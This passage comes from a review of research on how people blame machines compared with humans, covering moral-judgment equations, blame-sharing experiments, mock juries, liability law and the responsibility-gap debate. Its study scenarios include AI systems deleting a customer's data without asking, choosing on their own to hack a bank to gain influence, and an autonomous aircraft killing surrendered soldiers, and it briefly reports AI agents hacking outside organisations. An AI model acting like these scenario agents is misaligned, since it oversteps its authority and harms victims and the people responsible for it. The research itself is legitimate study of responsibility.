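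The worked cases change in the same way with all the terms restored and no fixed effects. The severe accident scores 0.57 for a low-agency machine and 0.44 for a high-agency one, much as before. But the deliberate wrong now scores nearly the same for both, 0.80 and 0.79, whereas the simplified equations gave 0.74 and 0.84. A developer could therefore expect people to forgive accidents more readily when a machine seems more capable of self-control, but these data give little reason to expect people to judge its apparently deliberate wrongs more harshly.

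The effect of experience is also uncertain, because its sign changes between the two analyses. The estimated effect of experience on the weight of harm was 0.089 without fixed effects and −0.127 with them. These estimates don't rule out an effect, so experience may still change how people judge a machine's mistakes.

### Problems with the fitted weights

The comparison between humans and machines in general is fragile too. With all four machine descriptions combined and fixed effects included, the weight of harm is 0.177 + 0.249I for humans and 0.256 + 0.169I for machines, where I is perceived intent from 0 to 1. The gap is 0.079 at zero intent and disappears at full intent, where both weights are about 0.43. Judging by the published standard errors, the gap at zero intent has a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way, so it could be zero. Without fixed effects, that gap is 0.130 and clearly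 above zero. The direction matches the book, which had far more data, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment alone isn't enough to establish the size of the gap.

The same person gave all the ratings for each story, a more basic problem that also affected Maninger and Shank's analysis of blame. Someone who disapproves of an algorithm running an evacuation may call its decision wrong and then rate the decision as more harmful to be consistent. Ratings of the failed tsunami rescue suggest that something like this happens, since people saw the algorithm's decision as more harmful than a human's even though the result was the same.

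Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that treating harm and intent as fixed inputs to the equation is a "heroic assumption", since the kind of agent affects both. They use the equation to describe broad patterns, and it does this reasonably well. It tends to predict correctly whether people will judge the human or the machine more harshly in a given scenario, but it may not show how people reach those judgments.

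Neither the book's moral function nor Zhang and colleagues' includes negligence, which people may also care about. Kneer and Machery found that people see more negligence in human accidents with worse results, and Nobes and colleagues (2023) found the same. If people also suspect that a machine's accident was a malfunction, and suspect it more strongly when the damage is greater, either function will count that suspicion as extra weight on harm, even though people would be judging the machine partly for the fault they suspect.

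Noisy ratings could make intent appear to count less for machines than it does. Some participants may not know what it means to rate a machine's intent, and answer more or less at random. This would weaken the measured link between perceived intent and wrongness for machines, even if people who understood the question used the same rule for machines and humans. There is some reason to suspect this, because without fixed effects, harm and intent explained 51% of the variability in wrongness for the human Alice but only 27% for the machines.

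Intent is also confounded with the topic of the story. In the Alice experiment, the acts most likely to look deliberate include plagiarism and discrimination, while the accidents include a car crash and a collision caused by a traffic guard. A difference in how people judge unfairness and physical injury could therefore look like a difference in how they weigh intent and harm. Participant fixed effects don't solve this, because they remove differences between people, not between stories. In the book, the discrimination scenarios and two scenarios about accidental killings, one involving a suspected terrorist and the other an ambush, were all high in both harm and wrongness. But participants judged the machines more harshly for the killings and the humans more harshly for the discrimination.

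Both sets of experiments also come from English-speaking countries. Within the US sample, gender, education, ethnicity and religion typically shifted ratings by only about 0.05. Differences between countries could be larger. If people in China judge other people more by outcomes, as *Moral mentalist or behavioralist* suggests, their judgments of humans and machines could differ less.

### Setting the facts instead of asking for them

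An experiment can avoid several of these problems by specifying what the agent intended and what happened. Research on human agents often uses four versions of a story. *Which Matters More* (2025), for example, used one with neither a bad intention nor harm, one with an accident, one with a failed attempt to cause harm, and one with a successful attempt. Any difference in how participants judge the versions must then come from the facts the researchers changed, regardless of what participants later say about harm and intent.

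Adding a machine to each version would directly test the slogan. If the slogan is right, turning a harmless event into an accident should increase judged wrongness more for the machine than for the human, while turning the event into a failed attempt should increase wrongness more for the human. The failed attempt is especially useful because none of the nine stories about Alice contains one. For harm of 0.1 and intent of 0.9, the simplified equations predict a wrongness of 0.54 for a human and 0.44 for a low-agency machine, but those figures are extrapolations.

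Stuart and Kneer came close to this test by varying knowledge and outcome in the fertiliser story. Knowledge affected judgments of wrongness far more than the outcome did, for both the robot and the human. This is evidence against the slogan, although knowing that harm will follow is different from intending it.

The seven experiments in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) give further reasons for doubt. They varied whether a human's or robot's action had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's thoughts, participants held both agents more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. Bad consequences also made the human's action seem more intentional, but not the robot's. So an outcome can affect judgments of a human by changing what people believe the human intended. In an equation with separate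 terms for harm and intent, part of the outcome's effect would then count as an effect of intent, more so for humans than for robots.

After the researchers removed descriptions of thoughts and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. Participants saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, for both humans and robots, and gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones. The researchers suggest that people interpret an action charitably unless the story mentions a guilty state of mind. Since the difference between judgments of humans and machines depends on a few words about thinking, it is unlikely to reflect two fixed moral philosophies.

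In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, Merz and Terrucha presented preliminary results in 2026 from an online experiment that used a game instead of vignettes. It was based on the "trembling hand" game, in which a player divides money by choosing one of several dice. Each die favours a different split but doesn't guarantee it, so a player who chooses a generous die can still produce an unfair result. Merz and Terrucha varied whether a human or an AI made the decision, whether the intention was good or bad, and whether the result was fair.

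Participants based their punishments mainly on the result. Intentions had only a marginal effect, even for human decision-makers, and when the result was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people judged humans by their intentions. But outcomes have a large direct effect on judgments of punishment in particular, as Cushman found for human agents in 2008. People might punish a human for an unlucky roll of the dice and still say that the human had done nothing wrong. The result therefore limits the idea that people judge humans by their intentions to certain questions more than it refutes it.

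Neither of these experiments repeated Hidalgo's scenarios or refitted the moral function. The 2025 studies by Meier and colleagues did not vary intentions and outcomes independently. A proper test would independently vary the agent (human or machine), the intention and the outcome, use several stories about each subject, and ask separate groups about wrongness and punishment.

It would also have to be large. Take only the accidents, with four groups reading about a human or a machine whose action either causes severe harm or causes almost none. If perceived harm rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while perceived intent stays at 0.1, the simplified equations predict that wrongness will rise by about 0.18 for the human and 0.30 for a low-agency machine. Dividing the difference of 0.12 by a typical spread of 0.275 gives d ≈ 0.45. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it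 is about

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.45² ≈ 155

The fertiliser experiment had about 43 people per version. If the smaller gap from the fixed-effects analysis of all the machines is closer to the truth, detecting it would take more than 700 people per version.

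## Dividing blame among the machine, its user, its maker and the victim

The moral function describes how people judge a single agent, but when a machine causes harm, several people have usually contributed. In one story that Nguyen and colleagues gave to mock jurors, Mr. V, who owns an online electronics store, shares a web server with his neighbour Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. V manages the server, leaves the files unlabelled and ignores two emails recommending a backup. U gives the password to an AI system and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning V's data. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that old orders no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to V, who loses $100,000.

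The victim could have prevented the loss of the data by making a backup, and the user could have prevented it by mentioning the data. The company behind the AI could have made it ask before deleting files. Some people will also blame the AI itself.

### Ratings and shares

Researchers measure blame in these cases either by asking people to rate each party separately, for example from 0 to 100, or by asking them to divide 100% of the blame among all the parties.

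The two methods can give different impressions of the same opinion. Suppose a reader rates V and U at 60 each for fault, then learns that the company knew its AI deleted files without asking, and rates the company at 90. The ratings of V and U can stay at 60, but their shares fall from 50% each to about 29%. With shares, a party can look less guilty just because another party was added. Ratings are better for predicting how angry people will be with one company, while shares are closer to what a court needs to divide a single loss.

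One common worry about how people will divide the blame is that a machine will act so independently that no human seems responsible for the harm it does. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper. Another is that the nearest human operator can take too much of the blame for a system's failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

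Surveys can show whether people blame the operator heavily or blame no human at all, but they can't settle whether any human deserves the blame, which is the main question in the philosophical debate about the responsibility gap.

### When the user or the AI chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado tested how blame changes with the machine's freedom to choose. Participants from the UK and the US read a hypothetical case in which a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic actually hacked into outside organisations.

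In one version, a user called Henry Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided on its own to hack the bank. In the last, he told the AI about his political plans, and the AI chose both the goal of acquiring money for its own influence and the method of hacking. Between 50 and 60 people read each version and rated Henry and the AI separately for blame.

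| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

When the AI chose hacking as the means, the user's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 27. It made no further difference if the AI also chose the goal, seeking influence for itself instead of trying to satisfy a vague request. People seem to have assigned blame mostly according to who chose the harmful means.

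People blamed both Henry and the AI in every version. They gave Henry about 50 points of blame even when he had asked for nothing illegal, and they gave the AI 47 when it was only following his order.

To compare a human and an AI in the same role, Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people and swapped the roles. This time, an AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking, either because the AI told him to or because he decided to after the AI told him to make money. Together, the two experiments include a human and an AI in each of four roles.

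| Role | Human | AI | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 | 29 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 | 40 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Chose to hack after being asked for money | 94 | 74 | 20 |

Participants blamed the human more in every role. The last row comes closest to a matched comparison for an autonomous machine, and its 20-point difference is large (d = 0.94). The gap was twice as big when the executor was following an order. People may think a person could have refused but an AI had less choice. Blame ratings for the human were close to the top of the scale, though, which limits how large the gap in the last row could be.

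The human and AI versions are not fully matched, since they came from separate experiments, and the average age was 38 in one and 45 in the other. Swapping the roles also changed the partner, since the AI executor had a human instructor and the human executor had an AI one. The kind of partner mattered in Awad and Levine's shared cars.

### Adding the developer

In those stories, participants could blame only Henry and the AI. In a further experiment with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but had released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had not tested it properly, and Henry had left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

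| Who chose the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants gave the developer about 80 points of blame whether the developer had seen the test results or skipped the tests, even though they thought the one who had seen the results could better foresee the harm (81 versus 62). Perhaps they thought that a developer who skips safety tests shouldn't benefit from not knowing the results.

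When the AI chose the crime, people blamed the developer more than the AI. This is evidence against a responsibility gap in public opinion, because people still blamed humans for what the machine did on its own.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that naming the developer reduces blame for the user but not for the AI. Without a developer, the ratings had been 50 for the user and 74 for the AI, so the user's fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5. This conclusion is less secure, because the fall for the user was only just significant (p = 0.044) and the two falls did not differ significantly from each other. Also, only the version without a developer mentioned that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign, so the developer was not the only difference between the stories.

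Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, with 50 people, provides a better baseline because it used almost the same text as the developer story but mentioned neither the developer nor the campaign. The blame scores were 45 for the user and 78 for the AI. In the developer story, the user's score was about 9 points lower and the AI's about 10 points lower, so naming the developer may slightly reduce blame for both. The effect on the user could be larger than it looks, since leaving the AI unsupervised should have increased his blame.

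These results also show that percentage shares can mislead. If we convert the ratings to percentages, adding the developer cuts the AI's share from 60% to 37%, although its rating fell by only 5 points. Most of that drop comes from adding the developer's rating to the total, whereas in Chen and Xie's mine story, mentioning the engineers changed what people wanted the robot to do.

People can blame the user less even when no other person is involved. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants gave the language model 70 points of blame, the tool 79 and the user only 28, compared with 45 for the user in the first experiment. A company that explains how the parts of its agent work together could therefore unintentionally shift blame away from its customer.

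### Assistants that only give warnings

Many AI systems only advise people, who then act for themselves. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied this with a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave spoken instructions or made the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either on or off, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. The 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows how much the ratings changed when the assistant was on.

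| Outcome | Change for the driver | Change for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 | +47 |
| Crash avoided | −43 | +137 |

Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the assistant, although most described the assistant as a tool. After a crash, they held the driver far more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. When the driver avoided a crash, they held the two about equally responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, so a human-like voice does not explain why they held it responsible.

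The AI therefore got much more credit than blame. Longin and colleagues compare this with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blamed a robot less when its action did harm. A simpler explanation is that the warning helped the driver avoid the crash in one version, while in the other the driver crashed despite a warning. A human passenger who shouted "look out!" might get the same mixture of credit and blame. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also held human advisers more responsible for good results than for bad ones. Their own experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show that people judge AI and human advisers by different standards.

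A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. Participants did not hold the device more responsible for a crash when it was on, which suggests that people divide responsibility between a driver and an AI, but not between a driver and a simpler tool. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by about 17 points, although this drop was not significant in the main statistical test. Some of the 28-point fall in the AI version might therefore come from having any warning system.

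*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports that in most studies, people are more willing to blame AI systems than ordinary devices such as vending machines, but are most willing to blame humans.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Participants in the bank and driving experiments knew what each party had done. After a real failure, people may know only that a human and an AI worked on something together and that it went wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation in four studies with 1,801 participants.

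Their stories were about a team of two, either two humans or a human and an AI, that processed bank loans. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but participants did not learn which member was at fault. They used sliders to divide responsibility between the two. In some versions participants imagined being on the team themselves, and in others they judged another employee.

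| Study and perspective | Human's share with a human teammate | Human's share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| First, oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Second, another employee, serious harm | 51 | 65 |
| Second, another employee, minor harm | 54 | 65 |
| Third, oneself | 48 | 59 |
| Fourth, another employee | 55 | 64 |
| Fourth, oneself | 45 | 56 |

The human's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI. The largest gap may be 13 points instead of 14, because Nyilasy and colleagues give one of the averages behind it as both 65.59 and 64.59. Their overall estimate for the second study fits the lower number.

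People assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. They did so even when they had to blame themselves, and when the mistake was only a batch of wrong file numbers that made another team work overtime. But the human doesn't always end up with most of the responsibility, since people in the first study gave the AI slightly more than half.

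Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the increase to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI works within limits set by its instructions and its role, while its human colleague can question or overrule it. If no one knows who made the mistake, the human, who has more freedom, seems more likely to have been able to prevent it. In the second study, participants saw the human as considerably more autonomous than the AI, but this difference statistically accounted for less than half of the rise in the human's share (5.3 of 12.2 points).

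The evidence for this account is also only correlational, and participants rated autonomy after they divided responsibility. An experiment could test the account directly by varying whether the human had the authority to overrule the AI. The fourth study does give some reason to think that autonomy explains the division of responsibility better than a broader idea of mind. Participants saw much less mind in the AI than in a human teammate, but the amount they saw did not predict how they divided responsibility.

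The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies, meaning they didn't publish their planned analyses before collecting data. This matters most for the first study, whose result was only just significant (p = 0.036). The later results were much stronger and all went in the same direction, so choosing analyses after seeing the data is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. But all the stories were about bank loans, so the results may not apply to other settings.

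Because the sliders automatically give the human any blame taken from the AI, participants may have blamed the human no more than usual and only blamed the AI less, as in Awad and Levine's shared-control cars. The result resembles a moral crumple zone, but researchers would need separate ratings of the human and the AI to show that the human absorbs extra blame. They should also include the AI's maker and the bank, which participants in these studies couldn't blame.

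### When the AI cannot be at fault

An AI system isn't a legal person and cannot pay damages, so a court has to divide responsibility among the other parties. To study where the AI's share of the blame would go, Nguyen and colleagues had 199 mock jurors each read two of four stories and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had developed and deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the 100% again among the other three.

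At first, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the electronics store's records without checking with anyone. Another gave it less because its behaviour depended on what the company had allowed. The fault jurors assigned to the AI was only weakly related to how much mind they saw in the AI systems they used themselves, although Joo found that describing an AI as more human-like increased its share of the blame. Jurors might have seen more or less mind in the AI in the story than in those systems.

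When jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, many moved some of its fault to the victim or the user. Whether most did so depends on the standard of comparison. If the standard is that the company should take on all of the AI's fault, which is one possibility, then 73% of the allocations that had blamed the AI moved some of its fault to the victim or the user instead.

But a juror could also scale up the other three parties' shares proportionally until they total 100%. US courts often do this when a party at fault can't pay. In a 1983 California case, for example, two defendants' shares of the fault rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% after the court removed the parties that couldn't pay. By this standard, only 27% of the allocations moved extra fault to the victim or the user.

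The 27% is better evidence about how people think, because the 73% includes jurors who only kept their original proportions. Together, the two groups made up only 26 of the 389 allocations that passed the attention check, or about 7%. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some of these jurors might have changed their minds anyway.

Even a small share of jurors can matter a great deal to an individual victim. In another story, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback without asking. The company behind the AI trains it on the file, the AI later reproduces long excerpts for other people, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. One juror assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI could not be at fault, the same juror assigned 25%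 to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor.

To see how this affects the compensation, suppose the court subtracts the author's share from the $100,000 and makes each of the others pay only their own share. The table compares the juror's new division with the two standards.

| What happens to the AI's 15% | Author | Company | Editor | Author can receive | Author receives if the editor has no money |
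|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| The others' shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | $88,235 | $47,059 |
| The juror's new division | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Compared with giving all of the AI's fault to the company, the juror's division costs the author $15,000 if everyone can pay and $25,000 if the editor can't. It also reduces the company's payment from $55,000 to $30,000. The company's share is also lower than in the juror's original division, so removing the AI helped the company in this case.

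Legal rules can reduce or increase this effect. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything owed from any one party at fault, so the author could get the full $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. The author still couldn't recover the part that the juror moved to the author. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so the author would have lost the whole $100,000 under every division in the table.

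In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned some of these rules and saw how much each party would pay. This rarely changed their decisions enough to cross a legal threshold. When a rule made a threshold matter, 10 of 258 allocations crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, but gave the same explanation as before. Most jurors, though, seem to have decided on fault first and accepted the payments that resulted.

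The jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, after training in what counts as legal fault. Real juries discuss their decisions and include people with less education. They also never assign fault to an AI and then have to take it back, so the study shows where that blame might go but not how often it affects real verdicts.

### Who should pay

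People may blame a machine and still expect its maker to pay for the damage. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, a 2023 paper by Lima and three colleagues, found that people considered both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more, according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary.

Wanting to punish a machine is different from blaming it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) surveyed 3,315 US residents on how much responsibility and punishment an AI program, a robot or a human deserved, and how much others involved, such as the manufacturer, deserved.

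The two main legal arguments for making a company pay for harm its AI causes treat the AI as either an employee or a product. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do at work. Under strict product liability, a company has to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove it was careless, partly because it can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers. The European Union is extending rules of this kind to AI products released from 9 December 2026. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

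A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions between developers and the companies using their systems, according to how much each contributed. This gives jurors' and judges' opinions about relative fault more influence over who pays.

### Who chose the harmful means

The results of the bank and loan experiments seem to conflict. When an AI hacked a bank, participants blamed it more than its user, but when a loan team made a mistake, participants usually gave its human member more than half of the responsibility. The most likely reason is that participants in the bank experiment knew who had chosen the harmful means, while those in the loan studies didn't and may have assumed that the human had more freedom to choose.

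In both sets of results, people blamed an AI less than a human in the same role, even when they blamed the AI more than the other party in the story. An AI that chose to hack the bank received 74 points, compared with 94 for a human. In the serious-harm version of the loan story, an AI teammate received about 35% of the responsibility, compared with 49% for a human teammate.

If this explanation is right, the human's share should fall below half when participants learn that the AI falsified the loan figures on its own initiative, and rise well above 65% when they learn that the employee told it to. None of these studies tested this.

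The driving experiment also fits. The assistant only gave a warning and the driver decided what to do, so participants held the driver more responsible for the crash. The jury experiment fits less well. Jurors assigned the AI fault in 37% of allocations for the deleted files, which the AI had chosen to delete, but also in 40% for the leaked novel, where it had reproduced its training data without any apparent choice. Some people may blame an AI simply for being part of the cause.

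The bank AI's developer received about 80 points of blame whether the user or the AI chose the crime. But the developer had either ignored a known danger or failed to test for it, so participants could blame the developer for its own decisions. Carro and Lagnado did not include a case where the developer had tested the AI carefully.

The jury experiment suggests that people might blame such a developer much less. In one story, scammers faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice, but there was no evidence that they had used the recording made with the company's AI. In another, a man was hospitalised after fasting on a friend's advice, while the AI's diet plan was safe. One group of jurors divided the fault in both stories, and the company received none in 85% of their allocations for the first and 91% for the second. People don't seem to blame a company just because someone used its AI, but we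 don't yet know how much they would blame a careful company whose AI chose to do harm.

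## Deciding whether a different standard is justified

People often judge machines and humans differently, but that doesn't show that they should. A different standard needs a reason that supports the specific judgment being made. For example, a good reason for making a company pay for an accident may not be a reason to call the accident worse or to blame the machine.

### Judging a machine by its record

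One argument for a different standard is that machines have no intentions. We excuse a careful driver's accident partly because the driver meant no harm. If a self-driving car can't intend anything, that excuse doesn't apply to it, and we can judge only its results and how carefully its makers built it.

Even if that is right, it doesn't justify judging a machine by a single result. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain why using the malaria drug Mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a product ought to be, which depends on its value, the cost of making it more reliable, the harm its failures cause and who suffers that harm. If no more than 1 in 1,000 patients ought to hallucinate, one patient's hallucinations can't show whether the drug meets that standard.

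If 10,000 people take a drug that just meets the standard, we should expect about 10 cases of harm. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about 30% of the time, so 12 cases would be weak evidence that the drug is too dangerous, but 30 would be strong evidence. Likewise, a self-driving car's accident rate over millions of kilometres is better evidence than one crash, unless investigators trace the crash to a defect. Participants in vignette experiments usually read about a single accident, and a machine's lack of intentions doesn't justify condemning it more than a human for one accident.

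### Paying without proof of fault

Strict product liability is an existing legal standard that ignores intentions and doesn't require proof of carelessness. This suits machines that learn, because victims who sue for carelessness usually have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and such machines may act in ways nobody could have foreseen. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, considers strict liability and public insurance funds plausible ways to compensate victims in these cases.

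Someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. In Simpson and Müller's example, a drug's maker may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates after taking it, even though selling the drug was justified. Strict liability therefore supports a different rule about who pays, without implying that the machine's action was worse than a human's.

Holding machines to a stricter standard can also put a safer machine at a disadvantage. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious accidents per billion kilometres, 60 of them through carelessness, while self-driving cars cause 70. Each accident costs $1 million. If human drivers pay only when they were careless but carmakers pay for every accident, the drivers owe $60 million and the carmakers owe $70 million, even though the self-driving cars cause 30 fewer accidents. If both had to pay for every accident, the drivers would owe $100 million, which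 is $30 million more than the carmakers.

A carmaker can spread this cost among its customers, but so can a taxi company with human drivers. This is a reason to treat companies differently from individuals, whether the companies' drivers are humans or machines.

### Time to think

A driver who meets a sudden obstacle has a second or two to react, while the engineers of a self-driving car have months to decide how it should respond. It seems fair to expect more of the engineers' decision because they have more time to make it.

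How much more strictly we should judge the engineers depends on what they could have anticipated. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 emergencies, 950 similar to ones the engineers tested and 50 new. The cars respond badly in 19 of the familiar emergencies (2%) and 10 of the new ones (20%). The engineers' extra time is a good reason to judge the 19 failures strictly, even though the cars failed less often in familiar emergencies. To judge the other 10, we would need to know whether the engineers should have thought of those situations or kept the cars off roads where surprises were likely.

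This argument supports a higher standard for the engineers, not for the car. It also applies to a bus company that has months to train its human drivers.

### One design in many places

A human driver's bad habit affects one vehicle, but a software fault can affect every car that runs the software. Suppose a fault causes one serious accident per million trips. A person with an equally dangerous habit who makes 1,000 trips a year would cause about one such accident every 1,000 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars with the fault, each making 1,000 trips a year, would cause about 100 a year.

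Comparing one human driver with 100,000 copies of a driving system is misleading, because 100,000 human drivers with the same accident rate would also cause 100 accidents a year. The number of copies is no reason to judge each accident more harshly, but it does give the maker a stronger duty to look for faults and fix them. One software update could prevent 100 accidents a year, while correcting one driver's habit would prevent one every 1,000 years. Copies can also fail at the same time, which may overwhelm hospitals or leave a city without transport even if the yearly number of accidents is no higher.

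### Keeping out a safer machine

The main danger of a harsher standard for machines is that people may reject a machine that would do less harm than humans would. Danaher warns that holding manufacturers to too high a standard could delay or block self-driving cars that would reduce road deaths.

In Zhang and colleagues' equations, a severe accident has a predicted wrongness of 0.40 for a human and 0.56 for a machine that seems to have little agency. Suppose public opposition were proportional to the number of accidents multiplied by these scores. Then 80 accidents by self-driving cars would provoke more opposition (about 45) than 100 by human drivers (40). The cars would need about 29% fewer accidents than human drivers to face the same opposition. Real opposition doesn't follow such a simple formula, but judging each accident more harshly could have this kind of effect.

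However, a machine that causes fewer accidents is not always justified, because it may also change who gets hurt. Simpson and Müller discuss several ways to reduce a risk of death among 20 million people. The first row of the table gives the risk if nobody acts.

| What happens to the risk | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| It halves for everyone | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
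| It falls for most people but rises for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| It falls for everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The third row has far fewer deaths than the second, but the reduction comes from making a million people five times less safe than they were. Simpson and Müller object to this. They accept the unequal reduction in the last row if no equal one is available, because everyone is safer than before. By the same reasoning, pedestrians could object to self-driving cars that reduced total accidents by protecting passengers but hit pedestrians more often.

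Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using autonomous weapons. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. The second condition is also a good basis for holding machines to a stricter standard in civilian life, because engineers can often remove a weakness from every copy of a machine, whereas nobody can shorten every human driver's reaction time. A self-driving car could be slightly safer than a human driver and still fail this condition if its makers left out an available improvement.

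### Letting the makers off

Blaming the machine may also protect the people who built or used it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima and colleagues discuss the worry that AI systems could become "responsibility shields" that receive the blame people should have received. Danaher adds that manufacturers might deliberately design robots that attract blame.

Suppose a safety test costs $200,000 and would remove a 30% chance of causing $1 million of harm. A company that would have to pay for all the harm should run the test, because it saves $300,000 in damages on average. But if people assign half the fault to the AI, which has no money, and the company pays only the other half, the test saves the company just $150,000, so skipping it is cheaper.

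A court would have to assign the AI's half of the fault to someone else, but some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors moved part of an AI's fault to the victim or the user. Blaming a machine doesn't have to protect its maker, though, because people can blame both fully. A maker that still pays for all the harm also keeps its incentive to run the test.

### Can a machine deserve blame?

Matthias's 2004 paper on the responsibility gap was about learning machines in general. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the aircraft did.

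The programmers may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits, and they can't predict or control every choice of a system that learns. The commanding officer accepted some risk by sending it out, but did not choose its target. In Sparrow's view, the aircraft itself can't be responsible, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and punishment requires suffering. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in the relevant way, we would owe it the same concern we owe a human soldier, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers with machines.

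Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be responsible for the people who die. Sparrow accepted that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible, but objected to a weapon that would typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths it caused.

Simpson and Müller reply with the example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed and trained the child clearly are. Likewise, people who send out a weapon that is unfit to choose targets are responsible for its choices. This reply is strong when those people know the weapon is unfit, but weaker when a careful army uses a thoroughly tested weapon that then does something nobody expected.

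Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in that case. They compare it to a well-built bridge that collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years. Making the bridge strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere, so the deaths are tragic but nobody's fault. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly argue that harm from a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is acceptable.

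The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a killing by an autonomous weapon is more like a murder or a bridge collapse. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons for bombing the soldiers, so the comparison with a bridge is imperfect. But if having reasons makes the aircraft more than a faulty product, it is harder to explain why the aircraft can't be responsible.

Danaher extended the problem to everyday robots. When someone suffers harm, people want to find a culprit who deserves punishment. A robot probably lacks the necessary mental states, and its makers may have had too little control over what it learned. Large teams also build robots, so each member may deserve only a little blame. Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. Under strict liability, the victim can be compensated even though no one deserves punishment, so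 the gap remains.

A company's senior managers could take responsibility for its robots, much as military commanders do for their troops. Danaher points out that this may punish people who don't deserve it. His example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general who was tried and executed for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines, although he was allegedly unaware of them.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) questions whether we should trust the desire to punish. Anger may have evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring others. If so, we would feel that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not they do, so the feeling is poor evidence that they do. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to control this desire when a robot causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. The argument shows only that the desire for retribution can't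 justify it, so retribution could still be right for other reasons.

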